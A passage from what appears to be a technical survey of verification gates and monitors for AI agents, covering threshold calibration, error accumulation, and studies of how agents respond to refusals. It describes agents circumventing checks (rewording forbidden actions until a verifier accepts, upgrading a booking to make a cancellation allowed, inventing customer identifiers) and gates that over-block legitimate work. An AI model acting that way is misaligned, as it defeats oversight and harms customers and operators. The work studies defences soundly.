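Papers often reduce the curve to one number, the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted action. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUC of 1. Judges with similar AUCs can still differ in ways that matter to an operator. Ray found three judges with an AUC of about 0.81 whose curves differed visibly at low false-block rates.

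### The best possible curve

A rule more elaborate than a threshold might seem able to escape the trade. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, sets a limit on what any rule can do. Suppose the gate sees some information about each action, and *i* is one possible value of it. The likelihood ratio of *i* is

P(*i* | violation) / P(*i* | permitted action).

If the gate blocks every action that looks like *i*, the numerator is the share of violations it catches and the denominator is the share of permitted actions it wrongly blocks. The gate therefore reaches a given miss rate with the fewest false blocks by blocking the actions with the highest ratios first and stopping once it has caught enough violations. At the last ratio, it may have to block only a random fraction of the actions. Any other rule blocks some lower-ratio actions in place of higher-ratio ones, and swapping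 them would catch as many violations with fewer false blocks.

No rule, ensemble or wrapper that uses the same information can beat this curve. A single judge may fall short of it by using the information badly, so a second judge may help. When Ray averaged the scores of three judges, the AUC was 0.839, compared with 0.814 for the best single judge, though Ray did not test whether the difference was more than chance. The gate needs more information to beat the curve. For example, PolicyGuard's verifier could not recognise a customer's consent until it could read the conversation.

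Adding judges also helps less than expected, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones, and that going beyond five added almost nothing. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for the effective number of judges is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the average correlation between the judges' errors. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 3.6. Both panels judged text rather than tool calls, so the exact numbers may not apply to gates.

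Suppose a gate blocks an action when either of two judges flags it, and each judge misses 5% of violations and falsely flags 2% of permitted actions. The gate misses only 0.25% of violations if the judges' errors are independent, but still misses 5% if both judges miss the same violations. The false-block rate is between 2% and 4%.

### Choosing a point on the curve

The right threshold depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that an action is a violation, given its score. Blocking it is the cheaper choice when

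*p* × (cost of a miss) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false block).

If a wrongful refund is 50 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the gate should block once *p* exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. By contrast, the Decision Gate in *Think Before You Act* intervenes only when the model assigns a probability of 5% or less to a required "yes". That threshold makes sense if a false block is about 19 times as bad as a miss, which may suit a chat about phone settings but is hard to justify for payments.

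The operator also needs to know how common violations are. *StepShield* (2026) describes a model judge that caught 95.4% of rogue behaviour and falsely flagged 5.6% of legitimate behaviour. In its test set, 8.1% of cases were rogue. Out of 1,000 cases, the judge would raise about 77 correct alerts and 51 false ones, so 60% of its alerts would be correct. If only 1% of cases were rogue, about 15% of its alerts would be correct. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found a similar problem in mainstream safety monitors, where 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms concerned safe runs.

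There may be no good threshold for hard cases. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) tested a guard on 125 adversarial or ambiguous actions. The guard caught every dangerous action only when its false-alarm rate was about 100%. When misses were penalised much more heavily than false alarms, the policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost everything to a person. Reviewers may also disagree on the correct label. Three reviewer personas (cautious, pragmatic and compliance-minded) labelled the same actions and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A measured miss rate therefore depends partly on whose labels are used.

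### How errors add up over an episode

An agent may propose dozens of actions in one episode. Suppose each action violates the policy with probability *q*, the verifier misses a share *b* of violations, and all these events are independent. A given action is then a missed violation with probability *qb*, and an episode of *H* actions contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *qb*)<sup>*H*</sup>.

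With *q* = 0.1, *b* = 0.05 and *H* = 20, this is 1 − 0.995<sup>20</sup>, or about 9.5%. A verifier that catches 95% of violations still lets at least one through in almost 10% of episodes. Reducing that share to 1% would require a miss rate of about 0.5%.

False blocks accumulate faster because most actions, about 18 of the 20, comply with the policy. With a false-block rate of 2%, the chance that the gate wrongly blocks at least one of them is 1 − 0.98<sup>18</sup>, or about 30%. In an episode of 100 actions, the chance of at least one missed violation rises to 39% and the chance of at least one false block to 84%.

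Errors are rarely independent. A judge that errs on one call because of a customer's way of speaking will probably err again on the next, so errors cluster in the same episodes. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) measured this for a probe that flags calls in which an agent leaks information. At a nominal flag rate of 5% per call, 69% of episodes would have at least one flag if flags were independent, but the actual share was 59%.

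Even if errors are not independent, the per-action rates limit the rates for the whole episode. The chance of a missed violation in the 20-action episode must lie between 0.5%, the rate for a single action, and 10%, which is 20 times that rate. For false blocks, the range is 2% to 36%. The 9.5% and 30% figures are therefore close to the worst case. Clustered errors would usually lower them but put more errors in each affected episode.

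These limits don't apply if the rates change. If an attacker makes the agent propose 20 violations in a row and the verifier has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. A refusal can also change what the agent proposes next, as Ray confirmed in runs with a live agent.

Whether to measure the rate per call or per episode therefore depends on what a flag does. The rate per call gives the reviewer's workload if each flag sends one call for review, but the operator needs the rate per episode if a flag stops the agent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) likewise recommends measuring alarms over the whole task that a reviewer has to handle. Keeping the rate per episode low can require a much stricter threshold. With a threshold that flagged about one in twenty episodes without a leak, the probe in *Pre-Crime for Agents* caught only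 26% of leaking episodes by their first leak.

### Setting the threshold from labelled violations

An operator rarely knows the score distributions well enough to calculate a miss rate. Conformal calibration instead uses a sample of known violations. Ray's version works as follows.

1. Collect *n* violations and have the judge score them.
2. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, *τ*.
3. Multiply *n* + 1 by *τ* and round down. Call the result *k*.
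4. Set the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score. If *k* is 0, block everything.

With 99 violations and a target of 5%, *k* is 5. A new violation gets through only if it scores below the fifth-lowest score in the sample. If it comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it gets through only if it lands in the lowest five. The chance of a miss is therefore at most 5%, whatever the score distribution and however bad the judge is.

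To limit the risk over a whole episode to *δ*, Ray sets *τ* to *δ*/*H*. This adds up the risks of the separate actions, so it doesn't require independence, but it does require a lot of data. For a 5% risk over 20 actions, the target is 0.25% per action, and the rule blocks everything unless the sample contains at least 399 violations. Calibrating on complete episodes instead, using the lowest score of any violation in each one, removes the division by *H*. Then 19 episodes can be enough for a 5% target, but whole future episodes must resemble the sampled ones.

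The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples and future episodes, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold with a miss rate above the target. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) aims for a stronger guarantee, that the miss rate stays below the target with a chosen probability over the calibration data. Its method is meant for judges that output only yes or no, and so have no threshold to adjust. It searches for a system prompt whose miss rate it can certify and that lets through as much legitimate traffic as possible.

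An average over all violations can also hide poor detection of one kind. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) therefore calibrates a separate threshold for each field of a tool call. It calibrated on three of AgentDojo's four environments and tested on the fourth, whose tools were not in the calibration data. The separate thresholds stayed within a 2% risk budget in all 24 combinations of model and environment, while a single aggregate threshold did so in 12.

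The guarantee no longer holds when future violations differ from the sample. In the same study, when attacks stopped repeating text verbatim, the violation rate under the old threshold exceeded the budget, averaging 4.8% and reaching 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating on the new attacks reduced the rate to 0.06% or less. More generally, calibration on benign data does not carry over when an attacker can influence the text the judge reads.

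Conformal calibration also promises nothing about false blocks. A gate that blocks every action satisfies any limit on misses.

### Ray's test of 23 judges

Ray tried conformal calibration on 23 judges, including open models, commercial models and dedicated safety classifiers. Each judge scored the same 132 instruction strings from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. Ray split the strings in half in 500 different ways, each time setting the threshold on one half and measuring the errors on the other.

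At a 5% risk target, every judge's threshold blocked everything. The rule requires at least 19 violations, and half of 35 is 17 or 18, so even a perfect judge's threshold would have blocked everything. At a 10% target, the sample is just large enough for *k* = 1, which sets the threshold at the lowest score of any violation in the sample, so one violation that looks harmless can lower it a lot. Gemma-2-9B, Ray's reference judge, missed 1.0% of the violations at this target but falsely blocked 78% of the user tasks (95% interval 66% to 90%). At a 20% target it missed 13.8%, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, so the data do not confirm that it met the target.

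The test is weak evidence of how a gate would perform in use, because the items were not full tool calls. The judges saw only an instruction, without its source, the conversation or any tool results. Ray labelled the items by source, but a planted request to send an email may read exactly like a real one. On a separate set of 60 serialized tool calls that Ray put together, a Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters met the same 10% target while blocking only 3% of permitted calls. The 3-billion-parameter version blocked 58% of them, and the half-billion-parameter version blocked them all. That set is small and hand-picked, but it shows how much the false-block rate for the same guarantee depends on the judge.

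A judge built for safety isn't necessarily better at this task. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 85% of the violations among the 60 tool calls but only 54% of the AgentDojo attacks, with a false-block rate of about 10% on both sets. Larger general models did not consistently beat smaller ones. None of the other 22 judges was demonstrably better than Gemma-2-9B on the AgentDojo strings, although the sample was too small to show that they were equally good.

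### Bounding the risk from uncertain facts

Some policies depend on several uncertain facts, and applying a separate threshold to each one discards information. Suppose an agent wants to send text based on two messages to an outside service, and a classifier estimates a 45% chance that the first message contains secrets and a 25% chance that the second does. With a threshold of 50% per message, both count as harmless and the gate allows the call. But the chance that at least one contains a secret is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

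In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) keep the probabilities and apply one threshold at the end. Their policies are in Datalog, like FORGE's. In their example, an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and sends the merged file to a supplier. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. The merged file is sensitive if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and the redaction fails.

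If the three facts are independent, the risk is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2%. But redaction may fail precisely when A is sensitive, which raises the first term to 0.1, and B may never be sensitive in those same cases, which removes the overlap. The risk is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 30%. An operator who blocks at 30% would allow the message if they assumed independence but block it if they assumed the worst case. The error can be much larger in other cases. If an agent runs the same redaction tool twice on one file, assuming independence means squaring the failure rate, although the tool will probably miss the same text both times.

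Finding the exact worst case requires searching all joint distributions that fit the known probabilities. The number of variables doubles with each additional fact, which makes the search too slow for a live gate. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probabilities of single facts and of pairs. Every real joint distribution satisfies the constraints on these probabilities, but so do some combinations of numbers that no real distribution could produce. Because the search covers all the real distributions and some impossible combinations, its answer is never below the true worst case, so the bound is called sound.

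They compared the method with Praline, an earlier system that also handles dependent facts:

| Benchmark | Praline, average time | New method, average time |
|---|---|---|
| Intercode (shell commands) | 1,015 ms | 221 ms |
| ATBench (agent tool calls) | 7,227 ms | 303 ms |
| Side-channel analysis of cryptographic code | 330 ms | 1,927 ms |

The new method was four to twenty-four times faster on the agent tasks but almost six times slower on the third benchmark, whose dependencies are more complex.

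On Intercode with a 20% risk limit, the method blocked exactly the cases that the full worst-case calculation would. A simulation that assumed independence caught 60% of them, mostly because it drew each probability at random from its possible range. When it used the top of each range, still assuming independence, it caught 96%.

These scores measure agreement with the exact calculation, not how many real leaks the gate stopped. The team generated the classifiers' error ranges at random and left out cases with more than 12 input facts and rules, because the exact answer was too hard to compute. On long runs that merge many files, the bound can rise towards 100%, at which point the gate blocks everything. The method also assumes an attacker cannot make the classifiers fail more often.

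### Checking only where the answer matters

Verification also takes time and money, and some checks cannot change what the agent does. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that stored a customer's address two months ago. It may be fine to send routine documents there without asking, but a valuable parcel may justify checking the address first.

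Suppose there is a 28% chance that the address is wrong. Declining to ship costs 10, a check costs 1, and the check gives the right answer 90% of the time. The expected costs are:

| Loss if the address is wrong | Ship now | Check first | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | **1.4** | 2.4 | 10 |
| 100 | 28 | **7.0** | 10 |
| 500 | 140 | 11 | **10** |

In the last row, even a successful check leaves a 4% chance that the address is wrong, which gives an expected loss of about 21. The agent should decline regardless of the result, so running the check is a waste. Wang and colleagues prove that when an imperfect check has a low enough cost, the best choice changes from acting to checking to declining as the stakes rise. A score based only on the age or source of the memory cannot reproduce this, because it doesn't depend on the stakes.

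Their gate, AMV-Guard, identifies the remembered facts an action depends on and estimates how likely each is to be wrong. It runs a check only if the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the resources the check uses. It recalculates after each result, and if no single check is worthwhile, it plans up to two checks ahead.

On ToolSandbox, a simulated set of phone tools, AMV-Guard used an average of 1.22 units of verification. This was 33.9% less than the 1.84 units used by a version that chose its checks in advance, and 38.3% less than a policy of checking everything. Neither AMV-Guard nor the version with fixed checks let through a harmful action that the gate could have judged, but 7.0% of AMV-Guard's episodes ended in harm, a figure that includes the agent's planning errors. On AppWorld, a second simulation, a simplified version reduced verification by 21.3%, but task success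 fell from 30.5% to 28.0%, and 7.9% of the cases that the gate could judge ended in a harmful action. With 100 tasks, the uncertainty is large. The researchers assigned the units to the checks themselves, so these reductions do not show how much time an operator would save.

Timing matters for programming agents too. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) compared alternative actions at selected steps while an agent fixed software bugs. With verification only near the end of the task (4% of steps), the agent resolved 76.6% of the problems at 1.29 times the original cost. With verification at every fifth step (21% of steps), it resolved 75.0%. The difference is small, but the extra checks did not appear to help.

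## What refusals do to the whole task

After the gate blocks the cancellation of booking K7Q2, the customer is still waiting for an answer. The agent may explain the policy or transfer her to a person, and either would complete the task correctly. It may also propose the same cancellation again, or upgrade the ticket to business class and then cancel it, because the policy allows business-class bookings to be cancelled. The refusal is correct in every case, but the gate's error rates on single actions don't predict which of these outcomes will occur.

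### Two systems with identical records

Ray demonstrates the problem using an agent that proposes two actions. The first violates the policy with probability *q*, and the second always complies if the gate allows the first. The verifier gives every action the same score, so its scores don't distinguish violations from permitted actions.

Two such systems might be identical except for what follows a refusal. In system A, the agent's next action is harmless, while in system B, the agent tries again and its next action is a violation with probability *p*. An operator who records both systems running without a gate sees the same behaviour and the same scores.

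Suppose the operator accepts no violations at all. The gate must then refuse the first action every time. In system A it can allow the second action, but in system B it must refuse that one too. The expected number of permitted actions that it refuses per episode is

- 1 − *q* in system A;
- (1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*) in system B.

With *q* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.5, that is 0.8 in system A and 1.3 in system B. Ray proves that no method can recover this difference from the verifier's scores and recordings of ungated runs, because the recordings are the same for both systems. Replaying rules over old conversations, as *NOMOS* and Kekatos and colleagues do, therefore shows which calls a gate would refuse but not how the agent would respond to a refusal.

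The response also affects where to set the threshold. The simple rule compares the expected cost of a missed violation with that of a false block. In Ray's model of a whole episode, the gate should block when

*p* × (loss from a miss) − (1 − *p*) × (loss from a false block) ≥ (future loss after blocking) − (future loss after allowing).

Here *p* is the probability that the current action is a violation. If a refusal tends to lead the agent to do something worse, the right-hand side is positive and the gate needs stronger evidence before it refuses. If a refusal usually leads to a safe ending, weaker evidence is enough.

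The score of a refused action can also help a gate predict whether the next action is a violation. In another of Ray's invented systems, the agent proposes a second action only if the gate refuses the first. The second action always gets the same low score, but it is a violation 60% of the time if the first action's score was high and 2% of the time if it was low. With violations limited to 5% of episodes, the best gate that uses the first action's score refuses 0.55 permitted actions per episode, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that uses only the current score and the step number, and 1.14 for the best gate with a fixed threshold.

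### A live agent behind a gate

Ray also put gates in front of a live agent, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and attacked it in all four AgentDojo environments. A judge model scored each proposed call, and the gate dropped any call whose score reached the threshold. Each row below covers 949 episodes.

| Gate | Calls refused | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
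| 7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The gate with the smaller judge stopped nearly all the attacks, but it refused more than three-quarters of the agent's calls. The harm from these refusals is clearest in the office environment, where none of the 560 attacks succeeded even without a gate. There the gate refused 85% of calls, and task success fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The gate with the larger judge refused far fewer calls, but its overall reduction in successful attacks could be due to chance.

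These results show that a judge's performance on a fixed test set may not carry over to a live agent. Because they compare two particular settings, they don't establish that smaller judges make safer gates. Gemma-2-9B, the reference judge in Ray's earlier test, did not significantly reduce attacks at any of the three thresholds tried. At its strictest threshold in the banking environment, it refused 35% of calls. Successful attacks fell from 12 to 9 out of 144, while task success fell from 41% to 33%.

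Some attacks succeeded only when the gate was on. Ray reran 389 pairs of user task and attack with and without each gate. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. With the larger judge, those counts were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that refusals can redirect an agent into a new attack.

This is plausible, but some of those attacks may have succeeded through random variation. Without a gate, 45 of the 389 attacks succeeded in the original run and 38 in the rerun, although the settings were meant to be identical. A pair-by-pair comparison of two ungated runs would show how many attacks succeed in one run but not the other by chance.

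### The Verifier Tax

A much-cited warning about refusals comes from Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran 2,970 episodes of τ-bench, covering every airline and retail task three times with each of two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Each model worked in three arrangements:

- **Tool-Calling** executes every proposed call immediately.
- **Triad** has the same model plan each step, propose an action and then verify it, using general instructions about correctness.
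- **Triad-Safety** works like Triad but also gives the verifier rules from the domain's policy.

When the verifier rejects an action, the agent receives the criticism and revises its proposal. Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely in most settings. They call this a "safety-capability gap". Each cell in the table below gives the share of tasks completed, followed by the share completed without a violation.

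| Model and domain | Tool-Calling | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

The rate of safe success was already between 0% and 2.6% without a verifier, and adding one never lowered it. The study therefore shows that verification failed to make these agents safe, but not that refusals made them worse.

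#### What the 94% counts

The introduction and conclusion of *The Verifier Tax* describe the 94% as a share of episodes. The results section defines it as the chance that the verifier stops a forbidden proposal before it executes, and gives 94.1% for GPT-OSS-20B in retail, so the figure counts proposals. If the verifier rejects a forbidden call three times and lets it through on the fourth, the interception rate is 75%, but the episode still contains a violation.

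Even so, a 94% interception rate is hard to reconcile with a safe success rate near zero. This may be partly because the verifier and the audit checked for different things. Most of the violations the audit found in GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes involved invented identifiers. In one episode without a verifier, the customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted it. A verifier would probably not have blocked the lookup, because under the instructions that Sah and colleagues print, it must approve every tool that searches for a user.

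The audit may also have been too strict. Sah and colleagues present one episode with GPT-OSS-20B, on an airline task under Triad-Safety, as a successful recovery. A customer falsely claims to have booked ten hours ago, and the verifier rejects the cancellation. The agent explains the policy, holds firm when the customer insists, and transfers the case to a person. It receives full marks, with no apparent violation. Yet the table lists a safe success rate of 0.0% for this combination of model, domain and setup. Either the example comes from a run outside the table, or the audit counted something harmless as a violation, such as an identifier the customer had supplied.

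The ungated airline agent in *NOMOS* completed about a third of its tasks safely. It used a different model and a different list of rules, so the gap is not entirely due to the audit. A safe success rate is also hard to interpret unless we know what counts as unsafe.

#### How often agents recovered

Sah and colleagues define recovery as completing the task after at least one intervention, and report recovery rates from near zero to about 21%. These agents rarely succeeded even when nothing interrupted them. Across the two arrangements with a verifier, they completed 21.3% of episodes with no rejection or tool error, 18.7% with only a rejection, and 7.7% with both. Harder tasks may explain part of these differences, since they may also produce more rejections and tool errors.

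The near-zero recovery rates apply only to retail episodes in which the verifier rejected an action on safety grounds. The discussion gives only three such cases for GPT-OSS-20B, and all three failed. Across all verifier rejections in retail, the model recovered about 17% of the time.

Giving agents more turns improved task success only slightly. In a separate retail experiment with GPT-OSS-20B, raising the limit from 15 to 30 turns increased success from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it further, to as many as 80 turns, brought no more improvement.

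#### Giving in after three rejections

If the verifier rejects three proposals in one turn, the harness executes the last one anyway. Sah and colleagues chose this rule to keep episodes from stalling, and their audit still counts any resulting violation. But the rule also means they never tested an agent facing a refusal that stays in force.

The rule itself had little effect on the totals. Only 28 of the 1,980 episodes with a verifier reached the limit. When Sah and colleagues recounted these 28 as failures, task success changed in only one setting, by a single episode. They did not rerun the agents for this recount, so it cannot show what the agents would have done next.

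A more important uncertainty is what agents did after the other rejections. More than 95% of rejections were followed by a proposal that the verifier accepted. The agent may have found a permitted action, or it may have reworded the forbidden one until the verifier accepted it. The published figures do not separate these two cases. A hard gate would refuse the same forbidden action however often the agent proposed it, so the figures provide little evidence of how agents behave behind one.

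#### The cost and the strength of the evidence

The arrangements with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as Tool-Calling. For GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, the average rose from about 32,500 tokens per episode to 90,100 under Triad-Safety. Some of that increase comes from the planning step, which Tool-Calling does not have, so verification accounts for only part of it.

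Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for a verifier tax as "Very Low". This is the lowest rating in GRADE, a system from medicine, and it means that further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. They chose it because the evidence is a single study on one benchmark, with no confidence interval for the main figures and no independent replication. Their summary table states the claim as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate), but the results of Sah and colleagues show no such reduction.

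Dantas and colleagues also suggest that refusals might derail an agent because its training may have contained few conversations with a refused action. The agent would then be more likely to make a mistake after a refusal, and each mistake would make the conversation less familiar and further mistakes more likely. In the worst case, the number of errors over *T* steps can grow with *T*² rather than with *T*. They present this as a hypothesis that none of the studies they reviewed has tested.

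### Why blocking sometimes raises success

The *NOMOS* gate raised task success on the airline tasks, while Triad-Safety barely changed it:

| Airline experiment | Without check | With check |
|---|---|---|
| *NOMOS*, pass^1 | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| *NOMOS*, pass^5 | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| Sah and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| Sah and colleagues, GLM-4-9B | 28.7% | 25.3% |

The *NOMOS* gains were statistically significant for pass^2 to pass^4, though not for pass^1 or pass^5 on their own. Reddy and colleagues found a similar gain with hand-written gates.

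A gate can help in the airline tasks because the airline tools accept forbidden changes, while many retail tools already reject them. In *NOMOS*, retail pass^1 went from 52.4% to 50.2% with the gate, a difference that could be chance. *NOMOS* attributes the decline to agents making changes in the wrong order, but it also reports that this mistake makes the ungated agent fail the same tasks.

The rules being checked probably matter more than tool design, which cannot explain the results of Sah and colleagues because their airline tools were permissive too. The gates that raised success checked the conditions for each change against booking records. The verifier prompt printed in *The Verifier Tax* deals mainly with identity, and Sah and colleagues acknowledge that their verifiers sometimes confused harmless identity lookups with changes to the database.

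A rule can also be so broad that it leaves no permitted way to finish. *NOMOS* tested this on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with a rule that allows payments only to accounts the user named or had paid before. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 0%, and task success under attack rose slightly, from 64.9% to 67.4%. Without attacks, however, it fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the payee's account number appears only in the bill. The gate refuses the payment, as it would refuse one to an attacker, because the user has neither named the account nor paid it before. The agent cannot fix that by replanning. In environments where legitimate work looks even more like an attack, the gate reduced task success by up to 76 points.

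**The agent's ability to replan** matters less when the right response is to tell the customer no. Most of PolicyGuard's gains came from such tasks, and airline gates helped even weak agents such as GPT-4o-mini. Finding another change that the policy permits is harder. The frontier models that Palumbo and colleagues tested behind FORGE nearly always succeeded, but they were tested on only six selected tasks and received an explanation for every refusal. No experiment tested both these models and the small models of Sah and colleagues with the same gate, so it remains uncertain how much replanning ability contributes.

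### A hard gate and a model verifier on the same tasks

*NOMOS* compares the two types of gate more directly. It tests its hard gate and its own version of PolicyGuard's verifier on the same 50 airline tasks, running each task five times with each gate.

| | Hard gate | Model verifier |
|---|---|---|
| pass^1 | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| pass^5 | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| Extra model calls in 250 episodes | 0 | 347 |
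| Increase in average running time | Negligible | 74% |

The two gates differ by one episode out of 250 in pass^1 and by three tasks out of 50 in pass^5, the latter in the verifier's favour. Neither difference is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two gates are equivalent, because a comparison on only 50 tasks can miss a difference of several points in pass^5.

The clearest difference is in extra model calls. The verifier needed about 1.4 per episode, and the hard gate needed none. This favours the hard gate for policies that code can check. The comparison is weaker evidence about policies that depend heavily on conversation. Also, the hard gate's developers reimplemented the verifier themselves for the comparison.

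### Coding agents with fewer permissions

The customer-service agents above usually learned why a check had refused their action. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, studied agents that got almost no explanation. They ran 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, which involve command-line work such as compiling software. Each combination tried every task three times at each of three permission levels:

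- full administrator rights, with open network access and a writable filesystem;
- an ordinary user account, with the network and filesystem still open;
- an ordinary account with further limits on its privileges, access only to approved websites, and a filesystem that is read-only outside a few working folders.

The operating system and a network proxy enforce these limits. The agent discovers them only when something fails, for example through an HTTP 403 error from a blocked website. At the strictest level, all 12 combinations completed fewer tasks and cost more to run, but in very different proportions:

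| Model | Change in task success | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 points | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 points | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 points | +21.4% |

Seven of the 89 tasks cannot be solved under the strictest policy. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The share of runs that timed out rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that ended with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. Agents generally kept working after a refusal, and the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%.

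To find the source of the added cost, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the strictest restrictions. With the restrictions, the median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. The success rate stayed at about 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. They attribute nearly all of the added cost to workarounds, such as building a set of tools from source code because the usual download was blocked. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

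Agents also ran into the same kind of restriction repeatedly. Under the strictest policy, runs that hit the network block averaged 10.5 network denials, while runs that hit a privilege restriction averaged 1.4 privilege denials. An agent can't tell from an HTTP 403 error whether the block is permanent, which may encourage retries. Some of the repetition may also come from installers that make several requests for a single command.

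The strictest policy reduced success mainly on tasks where it blocked the benchmark's reference solution. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks where the reference solution still worked, it fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. An operator can therefore run known solutions under a new policy before deployment to find the tasks it is likely to disrupt.

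Even the scoring program may be written for an agent with full permissions. On one task, the original checker rejected every solution under the strictest policy because it looked for a tool in a location where the agent could not write. When Davidovich and colleagues corrected the checker to accept a permitted location, the success rate rose from 0% to 80.6%. Their main figures come from the original checkers and therefore slightly overstate the losses.

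The study covers one benchmark, with three attempts per task, so small differences between models may be due to chance. It also changes general system permissions rather than checking individual tool calls against a business policy. Its most relevant finding for tool gates is that a refusal without an explanation can make an agent put a lot of effort into looking for alternatives, even when none exists.

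### What to tell the agent after a refusal

In the airline episode that Sah and colleagues present as a recovery, the verifier's message gave the booking date and fare class, noted that there was no insurance, and suggested a transfer to a person. The harness then added "Action blocked. Please refine and try again." The agent ignored the instruction to retry and explained the policy, which was the right response because no refinement could have made the booking eligible.

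A more useful message would distinguish between a refusal that the agent can resolve and one that it cannot. For booking K7Q2, it might read:

```
action:   cancel_reservation("K7Q2")
result:   refused; the booking has not changed
reason:   economy, booked 14 days ago, no insurance,
          flight operating
retry:    no; this booking is not eligible
next:     explain the policy or offer a transfer
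```

The result line keeps the agent from telling the customer that the booking is cancelled. The reason line gives facts from the database, which can correct a false claim about the purchase date. If the agent only needed the customer's consent, the retry line would be different, because the next step would be to ask for it. Listing all the rules a call breaks could keep the agent from discovering them one refusal at a time, as it must with the gates of Reddy and colleagues.

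Existing systems provide parts of such a message. PolicyGuard shows the agent what is missing, and Winston and colleagues use a solver that returns the conflicting constraints. Sah and colleagues propose verifiers that also return a safe way to continue. They found that when a verifier rejected an agent three times in a turn, it gave the same reason each time, so repeating an explanation was not enough to change the agent's approach.

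An explanation could also help someone get around the rule. Telling a customer that cancellation is possible within 24 hours does little harm if the gate reads the purchase time from the database. But if a verifier accepts the customer's word that she is ill, telling her that illness is the missing condition may prompt her to claim it. An agent that invents identifiers might even make the claim itself. The explanation can be more specific about facts that neither the agent nor the customer can change.

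None of these experiments kept the gate fixed and varied only the message. FORGE's agents received explanations and the coding agents in *Permission Denied* received bare errors, but the models, tasks and restrictions also differed. A direct test would use the same agent and gate with several kinds of message: a bare refusal, a reason, a reason plus a statement that the refusal is final, and a reason plus a permitted next step. It would need to count repeated proposals and new violations as well as completed tasks. It would also need enough tasks that require the agent to make a different change after the refusal, because an agent can pass many of the current airline tasks by changing nothing.

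## Detecting an agent that loops or stalls

Even a clear refusal may not change what an agent does next. The agent may keep proposing to cancel booking K7Q2, as an agent did on task 39 of the airline study by Reddy and colleagues. A progress detector checks the run's history for such patterns.

### Kinds of loop and stall

An agent can fail to make progress in several ways:

- It repeats one call exactly, such as `get_booking("K7Q2")`, and receives the same record every time.
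- It alternates between a few calls, for example reading the booking, checking the flight and reading the booking again.
- It varies its actions but changes nothing. It might search for replacement flights on one date after another without ever booking one or telling the customer what it found.
- It keeps proposing an action that a gate has refused, perhaps with a new justification each time.

Checks on single actions miss loops and stalls. A hard gate gives the same call the same decision as long as the database hasn't changed. An agent can therefore read the same booking ten times, or retry a forbidden cancellation ten times, and each decision will be correct even though the gate never detects the repetition.

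Ray's theorem also implies this gap, since a gate that only refuses actions cannot ensure that the customer eventually gets an answer. A progress detector enforces a substitute rule, such as "no call may occur three times among the last 20". Software can recognise the exact step at which a run breaks that rule, but the run may have been about to succeed. All the detectors described here use some substitute for progress, and they make mistakes when it differs from real progress.

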